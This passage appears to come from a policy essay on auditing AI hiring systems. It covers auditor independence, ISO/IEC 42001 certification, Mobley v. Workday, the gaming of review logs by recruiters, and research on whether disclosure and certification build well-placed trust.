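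An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, shows how much auditors' independence can matter. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied 473 plants over two years. For a randomly selected group, auditors were assigned at random, drew fixed fees from a common fund and knew that others would recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. Because these changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much the source of payment contributed. It is also easier for a second auditor to recheck a smoke reading than an AI system's fairness.

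A company seeking certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, chooses and pays its own certification body. The auditors review the company's documents, check how it works in practice, and usually return every year until the certificate expires after three. Accreditation bodies supervise the certifiers, and ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the certifiers' work, which gives some protection against lenient audits. The company still defines the scope, so a vendor could have its chatbot division certified and leave out its hiring product. An employer should therefore read the scope statement before relying on the certificate.

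SB 813, in the form that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025, proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models and applications, and that certified developers receive some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. This protection would give developers a strong reason to seek an assessment, but also a reason to seek the easiest one, so the state would have to recheck the certifiers' work, as was done in the Gujarat experiment.

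Connecticut has been more cautious. According to Mills, a law in force there since October 2026 stops employers from citing their use of an automated tool as a defence to a discrimination claim. The state's human rights commission may consider evidence of bias testing, but the tests don't protect an employer automatically. This is a better rule for employers because a test's value then depends on its quality.

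### What records decide in *Mobley v. Workday*

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplies recruitment software to thousands of organisations. He claimed that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says that employers using the software rejected him for more than 100 positions.

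Workday did not employ or reject Mobley itself, so he first had to show that discrimination law could apply to the company. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but she let the case proceed on the theory that it had acted as an agent for employers that delegated screening to it. Mobley had received one rejection at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, and that timing helped make automated screening plausible before his lawyers had seen any of Workday's internal records.

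In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 did. In June 2026 she let the claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group of applicants and to refuse wider class actions that could include millions of people. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's filings, which rely heavily on gaps in the evidence. To belong to the group, an applicant must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by certain features, and Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. Each employer chooses whether to switch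 the features on, and according to the claimants' own statements, 112 employers had enabled one and nearly 500 had not. The data the claimants obtained contains no ages, so their expert did not analyse age. Workday also says that employers, not its software, decide whom to reject.

These are one side's arguments, and the court will hear them on 9 March 2027. The software may have scored someone even if there is no evidence that it did. But good decision records would settle many of the disputed facts, such as whether an employer had switched a feature on, what score it gave and whether a person opened the application. Novak could establish all three from his record. Such records would also help Workday if they showed that a feature was off.

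Age bias is harder to audit, because if a company never collects applicants' ages, neither the company nor the applicants can test for it. The company could invite applicants to give their age and other characteristics voluntarily, store the answers apart from the applications, and release them only for audits. Some applicants would decline, but the auditor could calculate how much their missing answers might change the result.

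### When staff write records for the auditor

People may write a record differently once they know someone could use it to judge them. Brandes cites Chappidi and colleagues, who surveyed 100 practitioners about how record-keeping for accountability changes organisations. Most of those who reported a change described it as positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, put events in more favourable categories, or falsified entries. The survey shows that this happens but not how often, partly because people may not know what their colleagues do or may prefer not to say.

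Wright and colleagues connect New York's audits with a warning from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued in 1979 that measurements become less reliable the more people use them to make decisions. The employer has created this risk by logging how long recruiters keep each résumé open, which it does because Colorado's rules favour companies that can prove a real review. If a recruiter opened 54 files at once and closed them all an hour later, the log would show 54 hours of apparent reading.

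An auditor can catch this by looking for evidence that the recruiter doesn't control or didn't think to adjust. The auditor could detect the long lunch from overlapping times. The same reason for rejection in 40 records, or a burst of disagreements with the ranking in the week before the audit, would justify an interview. None of these signs proves dishonesty. For example, 40 applicants may all lack the same licence.

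Managers can reduce the temptation by not basing bonuses or discipline on figures that staff record about themselves. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to NASA's confidential system can get limited protection from penalties, so that others can learn from the mistakes. The employer could similarly promise not to punish a recruiter who admits to skipping the random sample, but treat inventing a review as misconduct.

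### Whether documentation builds trust

In experiments, openness about using AI has sometimes reduced trust, though companies often justify documentation by saying that it builds trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which more than 5,000 participants judged people and organisations that either disclosed using AI in their work or did not. Participants consistently had less trust in those who disclosed it. Trust fell by 16 per cent when a professor disclosed using AI for grading, and by 20 per cent when a graphic designer disclosed using it.

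The researchers found that disclosing the use of AI made the work seem less legitimate, and that rewording the disclosure did not remove the effect. But trust fell further when a third party exposed it. An employer can therefore expect its notice to make some applicants more suspicious, but it can expect to lose more trust if they learn about the ranking from a journalist. The experiments tested the effect of admitting AI use, not of providing evidence that the AI worked well, so they don't show that audits or decision records reduce trust.

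An explanation can help people trust a process even when its result disappoints them. In *How Much Information?*, René Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 students on an online course who had marked each other's essays. Software then adjusted the marks to correct for harsh or generous graders. Students whose grades were lower than they expected trusted the process less, unless they were told how it worked. The benefit disappeared when they also saw the original marks and details of the calculation. Among students who got the grade they expected, the amount of information made little difference to trust. Rejected job applicants are in a similar position to the disappointed students, though they have more at stake.

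Proof of an outside check can also raise trust. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people in Switzerland about imagined uses of AI. A certification label increased their trust and their willingness to use the systems, especially when the stakes were high. The participants couldn't check whether a system deserved its label.

Trust is useful only if people place it in something that deserves it. *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications* (Edelman, 2011) found that websites with a TRUSTe privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without one. Edelman argued that TRUSTe did little checking, so the seal appealed most to sites that needed it to reassure potential visitors.

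Some of New York's bias audits could mislead people in the same way. Gerchick and colleagues found one that marked every result in green, meaning "clear", although it used only test data. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening features, but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group.

Accurate information can also give people too much confidence in their own checking. In experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its answers but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

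The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that we should aim for well-placed trust rather than more trust. By that standard, a good audit summary should make people trust a bad system less. The employer could test its summary by showing honest versions to two groups of job seekers, one version with an impact ratio of 0.95 and the other with a ratio of 0.73 and an uninvestigated gap. If both groups trusted the system equally, the summary would be reassuring people without helping them judge the system.

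### What different people need to see

Cobbe and colleagues note that a company can bury important facts in too much information, deliberately or because it hasn't considered who will read the material. The employer shouldn't send everyone the same 80-page report.

| Reader | What they have to decide | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Whether to rely on the company's assurances | What the audit covered and left out, its date, who paid for it, and the findings still open |
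| Staff | When to distrust a score, and what to do then | Known faults with examples, the name of someone who can stop the system, and how managers will use the staff's own logs |
| Regulators | Whether the company obeyed the law | Original records and logs, data on groups, the auditor's sampling method, and a chance to rerun the tests |
| Affected people | Whether to object, and on what grounds | The reason for their own result, the data behind it, and where and by when to object |

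Regulators need the most detail because they have to verify the company's account independently. Customers need less, as long as the auditor is independent and the limits of the audit are clear. Staff need practical warnings before they use a score, since a model card in the system file won't help a recruiter with 300 applications to get through.

For affected people, an audit of the whole system is a poor substitute for information about their own case. Kerry Thornhill's Colorado comment on contestability gives the example of an applicant whom an employer rejected because the record showed four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve. An applicant who knows this can dispute the record or how the employer applied the rule.

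Affected people also have to be able to find the information. Students in the New York study who failed to find a notice had clicked through an average of 17 web pages. Consumer Reports, a partner in the study, concluded in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the required notices and audits. The employer could spare applicants this search by attaching the model's input text to every rejection email. Novak could then have seen that his forklift licence was missing from the text.
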